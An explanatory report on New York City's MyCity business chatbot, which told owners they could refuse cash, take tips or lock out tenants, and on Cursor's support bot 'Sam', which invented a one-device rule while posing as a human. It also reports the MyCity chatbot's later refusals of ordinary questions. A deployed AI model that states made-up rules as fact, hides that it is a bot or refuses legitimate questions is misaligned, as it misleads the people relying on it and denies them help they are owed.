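# Chatbots that stated false rules: New York City's MyCity and Cursor's support agent

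## October 2023: New York City's business chatbot and how such systems produce answers

The newsroom The Markup reported in *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) that New York City ran a chatbot for business owners from October 2023 until early February 2026, and that some of its answers would have led owners to break the law. According to the programming-education site freeCodeCamp (2026), the email support agent for Cursor, an AI code editor made by Anysphere, told customers in April 2025 that a subscription covered only one device, a rule that did not exist.

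Both systems ran on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes an answer piece by piece, choosing likely continuations. Such a program sometimes hallucinates, meaning it produces a fluent statement that is false or has no support in its sources. In both cases the operator, the organisation that offers the chatbot to the public under its own name, had given the program an authoritative role, so people took its answers as the organisation's own word on its rules or on the law. People who ask a city what the law requires usually do so because they don't know, so they are badly placed to notice a wrong answer.

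### The launch

On 16 October 2023, Mayor Eric Adams and the city's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, published a plan for the city's use of AI and launched the MyCity Business website, which included a pilot chatbot. In the press release, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including on how to comply with regulations and avoid fines.

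According to a later City of New York account, the Office of Technology and Innovation, which Fraser led, handled technology procurement for the site, and the Department of Small Business Services supported the content. At the launch, Fraser said an internal team had led the work on the chatbot "with outside partnerships" and that the interface came through Microsoft and its partnership with OpenAI, according to NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023). He did not give a cost that day. The underlying product was Microsoft's Azure AI. By September 2024, more than 19,000 people had asked the chatbot questions, according to Fraser's testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024).

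City officials had anticipated false answers and planned to prevent them by limiting the chatbot's sources. Adams told reporters that it was dangerous to let an AI search the entire internet, with all its misinformation. He said the city would restrict the chatbot to pages it knew to be correct, so users would get "the accurate and correct information". GovTech reported in *NYC Releases AI Action Plan, Business-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023) that the chatbot launched with material from only the Department of Small Business Services. The department's commissioner, Kevin Kim, called the chatbot "your new executive assistant" and said business owners would no longer have to go from page to page.

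*The New York City Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2023), from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, was more cautious. It lists inaccuracy among the risks of AI and gives the city three months to write preliminary guidance for its agencies on language models. The public was therefore using a language model before the agencies had that guidance. The chatbot's page disclosed that people were dealing with a machine and carried a disclaimer that answers may be wrong and should not be relied on.

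Adams's theory was partly right. Confining a chatbot to official pages keeps out false pages from elsewhere, but it does not help when those pages omit a rule, and it does not erase what the language model learned in training.

### From question to answer

The city published little about how the chatbot worked, but its descriptions fit a standard design called retrieval-augmented generation. In this design, the system searches a fixed set of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives the model both the question and the passages. The aim is a grounded answer, meaning that the passages support every claim in it.

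Reporters asked the chatbot, "Can I make my store cashless?", a question Engadget quoted in *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*. The correct answer is no, because the city council passed a law in 2020 requiring businesses to accept cash, so that customers without bank accounts would not be shut out. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists the law as section 20-840 of the city's Administrative Code, enacted by Local Law 34 of 2020.

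Before anyone asks a question, the operator collects its pages, cuts them into short passages and builds an index. To give an idea of the scale, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) cut 2,642 wiki pages into 11,612 passages of about 1,500 characters each for *DeclineCraft*, a test of how models handle missing knowledge. If another agency explains the cash law and Small Business Services does not, the explanation may be missing from the index, and no later step can recover it. A page may also be out of date, such as a 2019 guide that still describes cashless shops as lawful. These problems could affect many rules, since *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* puts those relevant to a chatbot like MyCity's at around 2,000 separate provisions, most of which have no bearing on any single question.

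When the question arrives, the system searches the index. Thakur and colleagues combined a keyword search with a comparison of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and kept the five best passages. This found the right passage for 91.0% of the questions that their collection could answer. A search may miss the right page when its wording differs from the question's, for example when an owner types "cashless" and the page uses only the phrase "refusing banknotes and coins". The search also returns five passages even when none of them is good enough. For the cashless store, they might cover related subjects such as card fees, sales tax and opening a shop, but not the duty to take cash.

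The software then joins the operator's standing instructions, the passages and the owner's question into a single text called the prompt. Whether those instructions tell the model to answer only from the passages matters a great deal.

Last, the model continues the prompt. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and picks one of the likely ones. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". According to freeCodeCamp's account of the process, an invented continuation can be just as probable, and the probabilities don't show which is true. The passages make the model more likely to produce text that agrees with them, but its training also influences the answer. It can misread the passages or fill a gap with something it learned in training. In an exchange that Futurism quoted in *Fight City Hall*, the New York chatbot wrongly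 said that a boss may take a cut of workers' tips, even though it cited genuine city rules on how employers report tips. The system had evidently found a related rule before it gave the wrong answer.

Suppose, then, that the prompt for the cashless store contains five passages and none of them mentions the 2020 law. The supported answer would be that these passages don't settle the matter. But when reporters asked about a restaurant, the chatbot answered, "Yes, you can make your restaurant cash-free", and claimed that New York City had no regulations requiring businesses to accept cash. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, first published by The Markup in March 2024, includes the exchange. If a missing passage was the cause, the model treated the absence of a rule from its prompt as the absence of a rule from the law. A lawyer who has searched the whole code can sometimes make that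 inference, because whatever the code does not forbid is allowed, but five passages are too few to support it.

Thakur and colleagues describe a related error, premise denial, in which a model denies that something exists because its sources lack it. They asked models about copper horse armour, an item added to the game Minecraft after their document collection closed. Qwen3 32B answered that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give no protection. FreeCodeCamp gives a business example from April 2026, though it is only an anecdote about an unnamed company. The company released a new feature but forgot to add it to its support chatbot's database, and the chatbot told a paying customer that the feature did not exist.

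New York City never published which step failed. The cash law may have been absent from the collection, the search may have missed it, or the model may have had the right passage and written the opposite. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the chatbot's answer, because all three failures produce the same sentence. Microsoft declined to answer The Markup's questions about its role in building the chatbot.

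### Why models guess

A model can also abstain by responding "I don't know" or passing the question on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, explains why models so often guess instead, pointing to how they learn and how developers test them.

In the first phase of training, a model learns the patterns in an enormous body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that fits this text well should be expected to make errors even if the text contains none. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, and it sorts badly when facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the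 training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong. Local regulations are partly like this. A model can know that New York shops must take cash only if it has learned that specific rule, because no general principle of commerce implies it.

Later training could teach the model to admit such gaps, but most of the tests used to evaluate models reward guessing. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a chance *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing gives a higher average score even when *p* is small. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

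The remedy they propose is to charge for mistakes. Choose a confidence threshold *t* and let a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying the expected score by (1 − *t*), which is positive, leaves *p* − *t*, so answering beats abstaining exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A mistake loses one point at *t* = 0.5 and nine points at *t* = 0.9. A model with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.6 points on average under the usual marking but loses 3 under the nine-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions so that a model can adjust to it.

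"Why Language Models Hallucinate" says that penalties should ideally match the real harm of each error, but that this is impractical because harm varies with the question and the user. For a shopkeeper, a false "yes" is worse than "ask the agency" because it can lead to a fine rather than a phone call. Even with retrieval, the usual grading still rewards guessing over admitting ignorance when the search finds nothing useful.

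The argument about what the tests reward does not show how much they have shaped any particular model, and research into the internal workings of models suggests that a tendency to decline is also present. According to freeCodeCamp's summary, researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism in one of the company's models that makes it decline to answer by default, and a second that switches off the first when the subject seems familiar. The model did not recognise the name Michael Batkin and declined to say what sport he plays. When the researchers forced the familiarity signal on, it answered that he plays chess. Words such as "store", "cash" and "New York" are familiar to any model, even one that has not learned the ordinance, so they could switch off the default in the same way. Nobody has shown that this happened in MyCity's chatbot or Cursor's support agent.

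### When the passages do not contain the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, tested this situation on models from the period when MyCity's chatbot was running. They called a set of passages sufficient if a reader could draw a plausible, definite answer from it. The model Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the sets, having matched human judgement on 93% of 115 deliberately hard cases. The test used 452 questions about current facts from one public collection and 500 from each of two others, whose questions often require combining several facts.

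Adding passages made the models more willing to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages and on 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is expected, since many of the passages contained the answer. But Joren and colleagues found that when the passages lacked enough information, every model still gave wrong answers to many questions on which it should have abstained. They suggest that any related text raises a model's confidence. Always abstaining in these cases would have lost some correct answers, because the leading models answered 35% to 62% of them correctly, by luck, memory or sensible inference.

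Newer models still have this problem. In 2026, Thakur and colleagues tested 27 of them using a copy of a Minecraft wiki from 31 March 2025. They wrote 700 questions that the copy could answer and 300 that it could not, because they concerned things added to the wiki later. Without retrieval, the models indicated that they lacked the answer on an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions. With five retrieved passages, they did so on 56.4%. Retrieval helped here, which seems to contradict what Joren and colleagues found, but the two studies used different measures. Joren and colleagues counted abstentions over all questions, including those the models should have answered, while Thakur and colleagues counted them only where no answer was available. Even with retrieval, the models responded to more than 40% of the unanswerable questions with an invented answer or an unfounded denial.

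When the models could request up to two further rounds of searching, correct abstention dropped to 46.4%, and accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Gemini 3 Flash abstained correctly on 71.3% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-5 mini on 70.3%, but Qwen3.5 27B, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, did so on only 15.6%. The test left out the strongest commercial models of late 2026, and a game wiki is an imperfect stand-in for a city's regulations. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) found the same weakness in smaller models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of questions whose passages were insufficient. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions whose passages were sufficient.

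Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, ran a small pilot that comes closer to a public advice desk. Each question had three parts, and most concerned rules, such as who must pay Britain's immigration health surcharge. The reference material covered only some of the parts. Given the material and no further guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say what it did not cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. The pilot had only 30 cases, all by one author, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the guessing is default behavior that an operator can change. The city has not said whether its chatbot's instructions contained such a sentence.

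Even with the instruction, the models made some errors. They tended to turn qualified statements in the material into absolute ones, which can be enough to make advice about rules wrong. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" on an English test became a flat requirement of 6.5.

An outdated page is harder to guard against. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested small models on passages that lacked the answer and on passages where a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one. According to Mohammadi's summary, telling the models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but failed when it was misleading. A 2019 city guide with the outdated rule that shops may refuse cash would be misleading evidence of this kind. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would repeat the rule, giving a false answer grounded in an official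 source.

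## March 2024 to February 2026: false legal advice, the city's defence and the shutdown

On 29 March 2024, five months after the launch, The Markup published *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* with the local newsrooms Documented and The City. HackerNoon republished the full text in January 2026. The reporters had asked the chatbot questions that an employer, shop owner or landlord might ask, and compared its answers with the law. They also alerted Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal aid organisation Legal Services NYC. She ran her own tests and received the false answers on lockouts and rent limits in this table.

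| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers | Landlords need not accept tenants on rental assistance | Landlords may not discriminate by source of income, except in some small buildings where they or their family live |
| Lockouts | A landlord may lock out a tenant | A landlord may not lock out anyone who has lived there for 30 days |
| Rent limits | Landlords may charge any rent | Limits apply to the city's many rent-stabilised homes |
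| Cash | A restaurant may refuse cash | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it |
| Tips | An employer may take workers' tips | Employers may not take tips, though they can sometimes count them towards the minimum wage |
| Schedule changes | No regulations cover telling staff about changes | Such regulations exist |
| Funeral prices | A funeral business may conceal its prices | The Federal Trade Commission forbids this |

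In every row, the chatbot denied a duty that the law imposes. That would fit a system that treats a rule as nonexistent when its passages don't mention it. The choice of questions also helps explain the pattern, since reporters who ask about real prohibitions will mostly catch a chatbot denying them. To find invented duties, they would have had to ask about things the law allows.

The voucher rule was easy to find elsewhere. Quartz pointed out that the city's own website said discrimination by lawful source of income had been illegal since 2008. But the Small Business Services pages that the chatbot started with may well not have covered this housing rule.

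The chatbot was also inconsistent. It once told a Markup reporter, correctly, that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members separately asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords did not. Language models' answers normally vary, but ten false answers out of ten suggest a high error rate on this question. If the chatbot had answered falsely 74% of the time, and each reply was independent, there would have been only a 5% chance of ten false answers in a row. A city employee who checked the question once might have received the correct answer and missed the problem.

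Other newsrooms ran their own tests the following week. The Associated Press questioned the chatbot on 3 April, as Offenhartz (2024) reports in *New York City's AI chatbot*. The chatbot falsely suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, not disclosing a pregnancy or refusing to cut their dreadlocks. It also told businesses they could use black rubbish bags and did not have to compost, which contradicted two of the city's main waste policies. When the AP asked about cheese that a rodent had nibbled, the chatbot replied that "you can still serve the cheese to customers if it has rat bites", but recommended assessing the damage and telling the customers.

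On 4 April the chatbot still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, though it had risen to $16 that year, according to Reuters' *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (2024). A day later, Entrepreneur magazine's *New York's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong* (2024) found that some answers in The Markup's report were now right but those on wages and cash were still wrong. It also found that the chatbot missed a law, in force since February, that requires shops to post prices including any credit card surcharge. Outdated information could explain the wage and surcharge answers, since both rules had changed that winter, but it is a poor explanation for the answer on cash, because that law had been in force for more than three years.

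None of these tests gives an overall error rate, because the journalists chose the questions instead of sampling those that business owners had typed. However, Andrew Rigie, who heads the NYC Hospitality Alliance, an association of restaurants and bars, told The Markup that a business owner had alerted him to inaccurate answers.

The Markup wrote that it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on the false advice. Neither the press reports nor the city's later audit identified a business penalized for following it. That is only weak evidence that the advice did no harm, because a shop owner fined for refusing cash has little reason to tell the press about a chatbot. Several of the errors would also have hurt tenants and workers, who never saw the chatbot's answers and so could not have traced the harm to them.

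### Whether to keep it online

Mayor Adams decided to leave the chatbot up. "It's wrong in some areas, and we've got to fix it," he told reporters on 2 April, adding that new technology has to go into "the real environment to iron out the kinks". He said only fearful people would run away from a tool because it was not yet working as they wanted. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* reports that his chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to the online map service MapQuest, which she said had made bad mistakes in its early days and was now "almost perfected".

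Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the Office of Technology and Innovation, said the chatbot had already given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers". The office told Reuters it expected to "significantly mitigate" inaccurate answers as soon as the following week. Microsoft said it was working with city employees to make the outputs accurate and base them on the city's official documents.

Brown's claim may well have been true, but the city published no count of accurate and inaccurate answers to support it. A more serious problem with the argument from public testing is that it depends on users noticing errors. A restaurant owner who reads that accepting cash is optional may not learn otherwise until an inspector arrives, and so has nothing to report before then. The people who exposed the errors in March and April 2024 were mostly journalists and lawyers who already knew the law or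 had looked it up.

Black said that the false answers she had received concerned fundamental parts of housing policy, and that the city should take the chatbot down if it could not run it responsibly and accurately. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, objected to the city releasing unproven software "without oversight" and called Adams's approach "reckless and irresponsible". Jevin West of the University of Washington argued that the stakes are higher when a government promotes such a tool, because people give government "a different level of trust".

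At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner of Small Business Services, said that "trust is the most important thing" when governments use AI, and that the chatbot had earned it. He alluded to the lawsuit over a false answer from Air Canada's chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." He said the city could not risk losing that trust "even one time". By that standard, the city should have found the errors before the public did, which is hard to reconcile with Adams's method of finding them through public use. Rakesh Malhotra, whose company Nuvalence had worked on the tool with Kim's department, told the same panel to "expect some bumps".

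Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who directs a centre for technological responsibility at Brown University, wrote that if a chatbot replaces a person, "you lose accountability while not getting anything in return". The claim that nothing is gained goes too far, since a chatbot answers at night and without a queue, an advantage Kim had named. His point about accountability is stronger. A supervisor can ask an employee who misstates the law where the mistake came from and correct it, whereas the city and Microsoft did not answer when Reuters asked what was causing the chatbot's errors.

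Rigie commended the city for trying to help small businesses but wanted the errors fixed at once, because wrong legal information could be "a massive liability". He told Reuters that if an owner has to go back to a lawyer to check each answer, "it defeats the purpose".

The city could also have chosen a more restricted kind of chatbot. Ted Ross, the chief information officer of Los Angeles, told the AP that his city closely curated its chatbots' content and did not use large language models for them. New York's Department of Youth and Community Development has used a similar chatbot, with preset answers about after-school and family programmes, since 2020. It averages 2,100 requests a day, according to City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026). Such a chatbot can show an outdated or wrong answer, but it cannot generate a new rule. It also covers only the questions that staff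 have prepared for.

### The disclaimers

Before The Markup's report, the city described the chatbot on its page as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". In a small note, the city added that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". It also suggested checking answers against the links provided with them, although the chatbot often provided none.

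Within days of the report, the city changed the page. The new text described the chatbot more prominently as "a beta product" whose responses might be "inaccurate or incomplete", and it told visitors to always double-check them. It also said, "Do not use its responses as legal or professional advice." Offenhartz wrote that the city had strengthened an existing caveat, but The Markup's description of the earlier page mentions no caveat about legal advice.

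The city cited the warnings in its defence. Brown told Engadget that the site disclosed the risks and asked users to double-check the answers, in line with the city's principles of "reliability and transparency". A disclaimer makes a site more transparent but doesn't make its answers more reliable. This one also conflicted with the purpose of the service, because the city had offered the chatbot as a way to learn about regulations and avoid fines, and was now telling owners not to rely on it for legal advice.

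The warning was on the page around the chatbot and evidently did not affect the model's answers. On 2 April, The Markup asked, "Can I use this bot for professional business advice?" The chatbot replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." Some of its answers seemed to be changing by then. A tenant lawyer, Patrick Tyrrell, had asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and got a flat no. When reporters asked it the same question twice, they got two very different replies, one of which described the chatbot as an AI language model and "not a lawyer".

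### A newer model and narrower answers

In the summer of 2024, the city replaced the chatbot's original model, GPT-3.5, with the more capable GPT-4. Matthew Fraser, the chief technology officer, described the change at a city council hearing on 30 September, transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). He said the city had also added controls, so that users who asked a question beyond the chatbot's scope now saw a message telling them so and pointing them to the disclaimer.

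Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez told Fraser that people had received inaccurate information about starting a business and finding permits as recently as the previous week. Fraser played down the earlier errors, saying his staff had looked up every time someone had asked one of the questions in the press reports and had found few errors beyond those reported. The check was sensible because it used the city's own records of the chatbot's answers. But Fraser gave no numbers, and his account is hard to reconcile with ten wrong answers out of ten on housing vouchers, unless he counted those among the reported cases.

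Gutiérrez also asked about testing before the launch. Fraser said there had been "a substantial amount" in-house, and that members of the public had also tried the chatbot and commented on its look and feel, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024). Such trials can show whether people like a tool, but participants who do not know the law cannot judge whether its legal answers are correct.

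The city nevertheless planned to expand the chatbot's role. In citymeetings.nyc's *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality* (2024), Fraser said that more than 70% of calls to 311, New York's information and complaints line, are requests for information that need no action from an agency. He presented the business chatbot as a first, limited test of whether AI could take over some of those calls, and said the test had gone very well. At the same hearing, state senator Kristen Gonzalez called the release "a major error" and asked for clear regulation before governments deploy such systems, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Kristen Gonzalez, New York State Senator, on MyCity portal* (2024). In March 2025 the city added material from 311 to the chatbot, extending it from business rules to city services in general.

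### The Comptroller's audit

The New York City Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, carried out the fullest check of the expanded chatbot as part of an audit of the whole MyCity project. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) was published on 30 December 2025. By then the chatbot's most visible fault was refusing questions that it should have answered. When people asked about rubbish collection, business licences or cash assistance, it replied, "My knowledge is currently limited to New York City government topics." In one set of 48 questions that it should have handled, it left 23 on government services unanswered, including one about who the mayor was.

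Small changes in wording could determine whether the chatbot answered a question. It gave a detailed reply about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old", and writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also affected the results. The auditors noted that this could disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language. When they asked twice whether a restaurant could put its rubbish five feet from its property line, the chatbot refused to answer the first time and gave a detailed answer the second.

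A business owner is safer being refused an answer than being wrongly told that something is legal, so the controls may have made the chatbot less dangerous. They also made it less useful, and they evidently did not distinguish the questions it could answer from those it could not. The auditors also reported inaccurate answers, but most of the examples they published are refusals or inconsistencies, not advice to break the law.

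The Office of Technology and Innovation rejected the criticism. In its reply of 19 December, which the New York City Comptroller (2025) printed with the audit, the office said the chatbot was more than 95% accurate week after week and had "nearly zero hallucinations". It accused the auditors of relying on "isolated examples without proportional context". The auditors answered that the office had divided its accurate answers by the number of prompts recorded instead of the larger number of questions asked. Using all the questions, they calculated accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The office's rate also left out answers its own reviewers had marked "Room for Improvement".

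The two sides similarly disagreed about user feedback. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 users rated the chatbot with a thumbs up or down, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction, while the office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, or roughly 50 out of 2,200. The office's figure counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure covers only the small group who chose to respond, which annoyed users may be more likely to do. Neither figure measures whether the chatbot stated the rules correctly.

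The office had a point, since a handful of bad examples cannot show how often a system fails. But its own figure of 95% accuracy is not very reassuring for a service that explains legal duties, because 2,200 questions would produce about 110 inaccurate answers in two months. An average also mixes questions of very different importance, such as when the city collects rubbish and whether an employer may fire someone.

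The auditors recommended red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The office replied that it already did this and reviewed the chatbot's responses every week. As evidence, it supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which had too little detail to show whether the testers had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. More than two years after the chatbot's launch, officials also told the auditors that they had no plans to take it out of beta testing.

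### Closure and cost

Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026 and announced later that month that the city would shut down the chatbot. At a press conference on the city's $12 billion budget gap, he called it "functionally unusable" and said it had been costing "around half a million dollars". His spokesperson, Dora Pekec, told The Markup that a member of Mamdani's transition team had seen its joint reporting with The City and suggested to him that cutting the chatbot could save money.

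Mamdani conceded that the sum, which is about 0.004% of the gap, would not close it. He presented the chatbot as an example of how the previous administration had spent money without accounting for the real cost of its programmes. How much the closure saved is unclear. The city had reportedly paid nearly $600,000 just to build the chatbot's foundations, and if the mayor's figure refers to that work, the money had already been spent. The cost of upkeep is unknown. In citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024), Fraser says city staff maintained the chatbot and the city paid for the vendor's licences, but he gives no amount.

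Towards the end, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it, and the page told them to "ask an NYC government question only". The Markup reported on 4 February 2026 that the city had taken the chatbot down. Futurism quoted the notice that replaced it, which said that "the Chatbot beta test has ended" and sent people to the city's main website.

The city kept using AI elsewhere, including for 311. In March 2025, Fraser had told the council that AI chat assistants would help people file 311 requests without repeating information, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Upcoming AI enhancements for 311 system* (2025). The 311 app also gained a tool that matches a user's photo of a problem to the relevant service request types.

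By October 2026 the 311 app was steering users towards an AI-enabled "Smart Search". Donnelly (2026), in *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks*, describes trying it one night after firefighters had traced a foul smell in his building to a sewer backup. He typed in "sewer backup", and the search did not return the right answer. This is one person's experience with one query. Donnelly could also tell immediately that the search had failed, whereas a shop owner reading a false rule about cash could not have known it was wrong.

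## April 2025: Cursor's support agent invents a login rule

Cursor is a code editor that uses language models to suggest, write and correct code. Anysphere launched it in 2023. According to Goldman (2025), *A customer support AI went rogue*, Cursor was bringing in $100 million a year by April 2025, and the company was reportedly discussing with investors a valuation of nearly $10 billion.

When customers emailed Cursor for help, a language model usually answered first. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes The Register, a technology site, which reported cofounder Michael Truell's later statement that the company used "AI-assisted responses as the first filter for email support". Truell also called the sender a "front-line AI support bot", which suggests that the model wrote the replies itself rather than drafting them for a person to edit. The bot signed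 its emails "Sam", and the company did not label them as machine-written.

### The email and the cancellations

On Monday 14 April 2025, a developer who posts on Reddit as BrokenToasterOven was moving between a desktop, a laptop and a remote machine. Each time the developer logged in on one machine, Cursor logged them out on the others. The developer emailed support and quickly got a reply from Sam.

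Sam replied that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription" and called this "a core security feature", according to Creative Collaboration's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), a partial repost of an Ars Technica report. Sam described the logouts as expected under a new policy. The developer did not suspect Sam was a machine.

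BrokenToasterOven posted the complaint on r/cursor, the Reddit forum about the editor, and the story also reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Readers treated the email as official confirmation that Anysphere had changed its rules. One wrote that working on several devices was "table stakes for devs", a basic requirement. BrokenToasterOven wrote, "I literally just cancelled my sub," and added that their workplace was dropping Cursor altogether. Several others said they were cancelling too. The forum's moderators then locked the thread and removed the original post, but the press reported the story within days.

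### The bug behind the logouts

Cursor was logging people out, but not for the reason Sam gave. Truell said Anysphere had recently changed the software to make sessions more secure and was checking whether the change had caused the problem. The Register later reported that the cause appeared to be a race condition that arose on slow connections and created unwanted sessions.

In a race condition, the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and the programmers have not allowed for every order. During a login, for example, the editor could ask the server for a session. Before the reply arrives, another part of the editor finds no session and sends its own request, so the server creates two sessions. On a fast connection, the first reply arrives in time and the editor never sends the second request. A developer testing the program on a good office network might never see the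 fault.

Customers had reported much the same thing on Cursor's forum. In the thread *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, a user said an ordinary login on a Windows machine created more than ten active sessions and logged out another device. Others replied that version 0.48.9 of the editor had this problem and that going back to 0.48.7 fixed it. These reports suggest that a software update was the cause, whereas Truell attributed the problem to slow connections. They could both be right if the update introduced the race condition.

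One customer noticed that two Cursor windows on the same computer could log each other out, which a one-device limit could not explain.

Sam probably had no document that contained the right answer, and it guessed instead of declining to answer. Anysphere was still investigating the fault when Truell replied on Reddit, so even a perfect search of the company's help pages would not have found the cause.

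### Why customers believed it

Sam's explanation matched what customers saw, since logging in on a second machine ended the session on the first. The supposed rule also had a plausible motive, because many software companies restrict subscription sharing. The explanation came from Cursor's official support address.

Some customers had arrived at a similar explanation themselves. In *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, an undated thread on Cursor's forum, people who kept having to log in complained about "this rule" and said the company had not mentioned the restriction when they bought the product. One defended it as a way to stop account sharing. In another thread, *Frequent Re-login Issues with Cursor Across Multiple Devices*, a user thought the login policy had become stricter, and someone replied, "Just buy two cursor accounts." None of these posts mentioned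 Sam's email, so the logouts alone may have led users to suspect a new policy.

The false explanation made a technical fault look like a business decision. Customers who think they have found a bug can report it and wait for a fix, or go back to an older version as some forum users did. Customers who believe the company has deliberately limited them to one machine have no reason to wait, so they must accept the limit, pay for a second subscription or leave. Sam's answer also discouraged the developer from sending support more details that might have helped the engineers find the fault.

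### Cursor's actual rules

Truell flatly denied that the policy existed, but in *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a thread on the company's forum, someone writing on Cursor's behalf said it was true that "you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time". The same person said the company wanted to support people who switched between machines, blamed the logouts on changes with "unintended side effects" and expected a fix within 24 hours.

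Other replies also distinguished between owning several machines and using them at once. In *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, a respondent said this was technically possible but that "our system might see this as abuse" and log one device out. A reply in *Clarification on Device Usage Limits for Cursor Pro Account* said users could have at least two or three devices, but warned that simultaneous use was not working and might lead Cursor to restrict the account. In *Can i use one cursor acount for both my windows and macbook*, the respondent said only that they thought there was a limit of two or three devices.

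Later answers were also restrictive. By July 2025, v-machine had been advised to use an account on one machine at a time (*macOs with virtualized Fedora*). In 2026, Natan_Valim_Cardoso asked about lending an account to siblings and was told that sharing accounts broke the terms of service (*Can multiple people use one Cursor account?*).

Sam's rule was stricter than any of these. It would have stopped a developer from using one subscription on an office desktop and then on a laptop at home, which the forum replies allowed. Truell's statement that customers were "free to use Cursor on multiple machines" also contradicts Sam's rule, though it leaves open whether they could use them at the same time.

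Sam may therefore have distorted a real restriction instead of inventing a rule. If the agent had access to forum replies like these, it could have turned "one machine at a time" into "one device per subscription", much as the models in Mohammadi's pilot turned qualified statements into absolute ones. But most of the posts are undated, and there is no public evidence that Sam had access to them. The posts do show that customers could get different answers about devices even without Sam.

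### The company's response

A Cursor representative replied on Reddit about three hours after the complaint, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. The Register identified the representative as Truell. "Hey! We have no such policy," his message began. He said the AI support bot had given an incorrect response. He also apologised for the confusion and pointed customers to the settings page that lists their active sessions.

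Truell apologised again on Hacker News and said the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue. He said Anysphere would clearly label any AI responses used for email support from then on. The company had also fixed the logout fault by the time The Register published its report.

Goldman wrote that Truell's apology "seemed like too little, too late" and that Cursor did not answer Fortune's request for comment. The criticism of the timing seems harsh, since Truell corrected the false rule within hours, while New York City left its chatbot online for almost two years after reporters exposed its errors. But people had already acted on the email before Truell corrected it. Other customers may also have received the same answer, and a correction on Reddit reaches only those who read it or hear about it. It is not publicly known whether Anysphere wrote to these customers.

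### The name "Sam"

Many critics, including users, complained about Cursor's lack of transparency as well as the false rule. Cassie Kozyrkov, an AI adviser and formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote on LinkedIn that Cursor had failed to tell users that Sam was a bot. Goldman quotes her argument that AI makes mistakes and can't take responsibility for them, so the company must, and that users "hate being tricked by a machine posing as a human".

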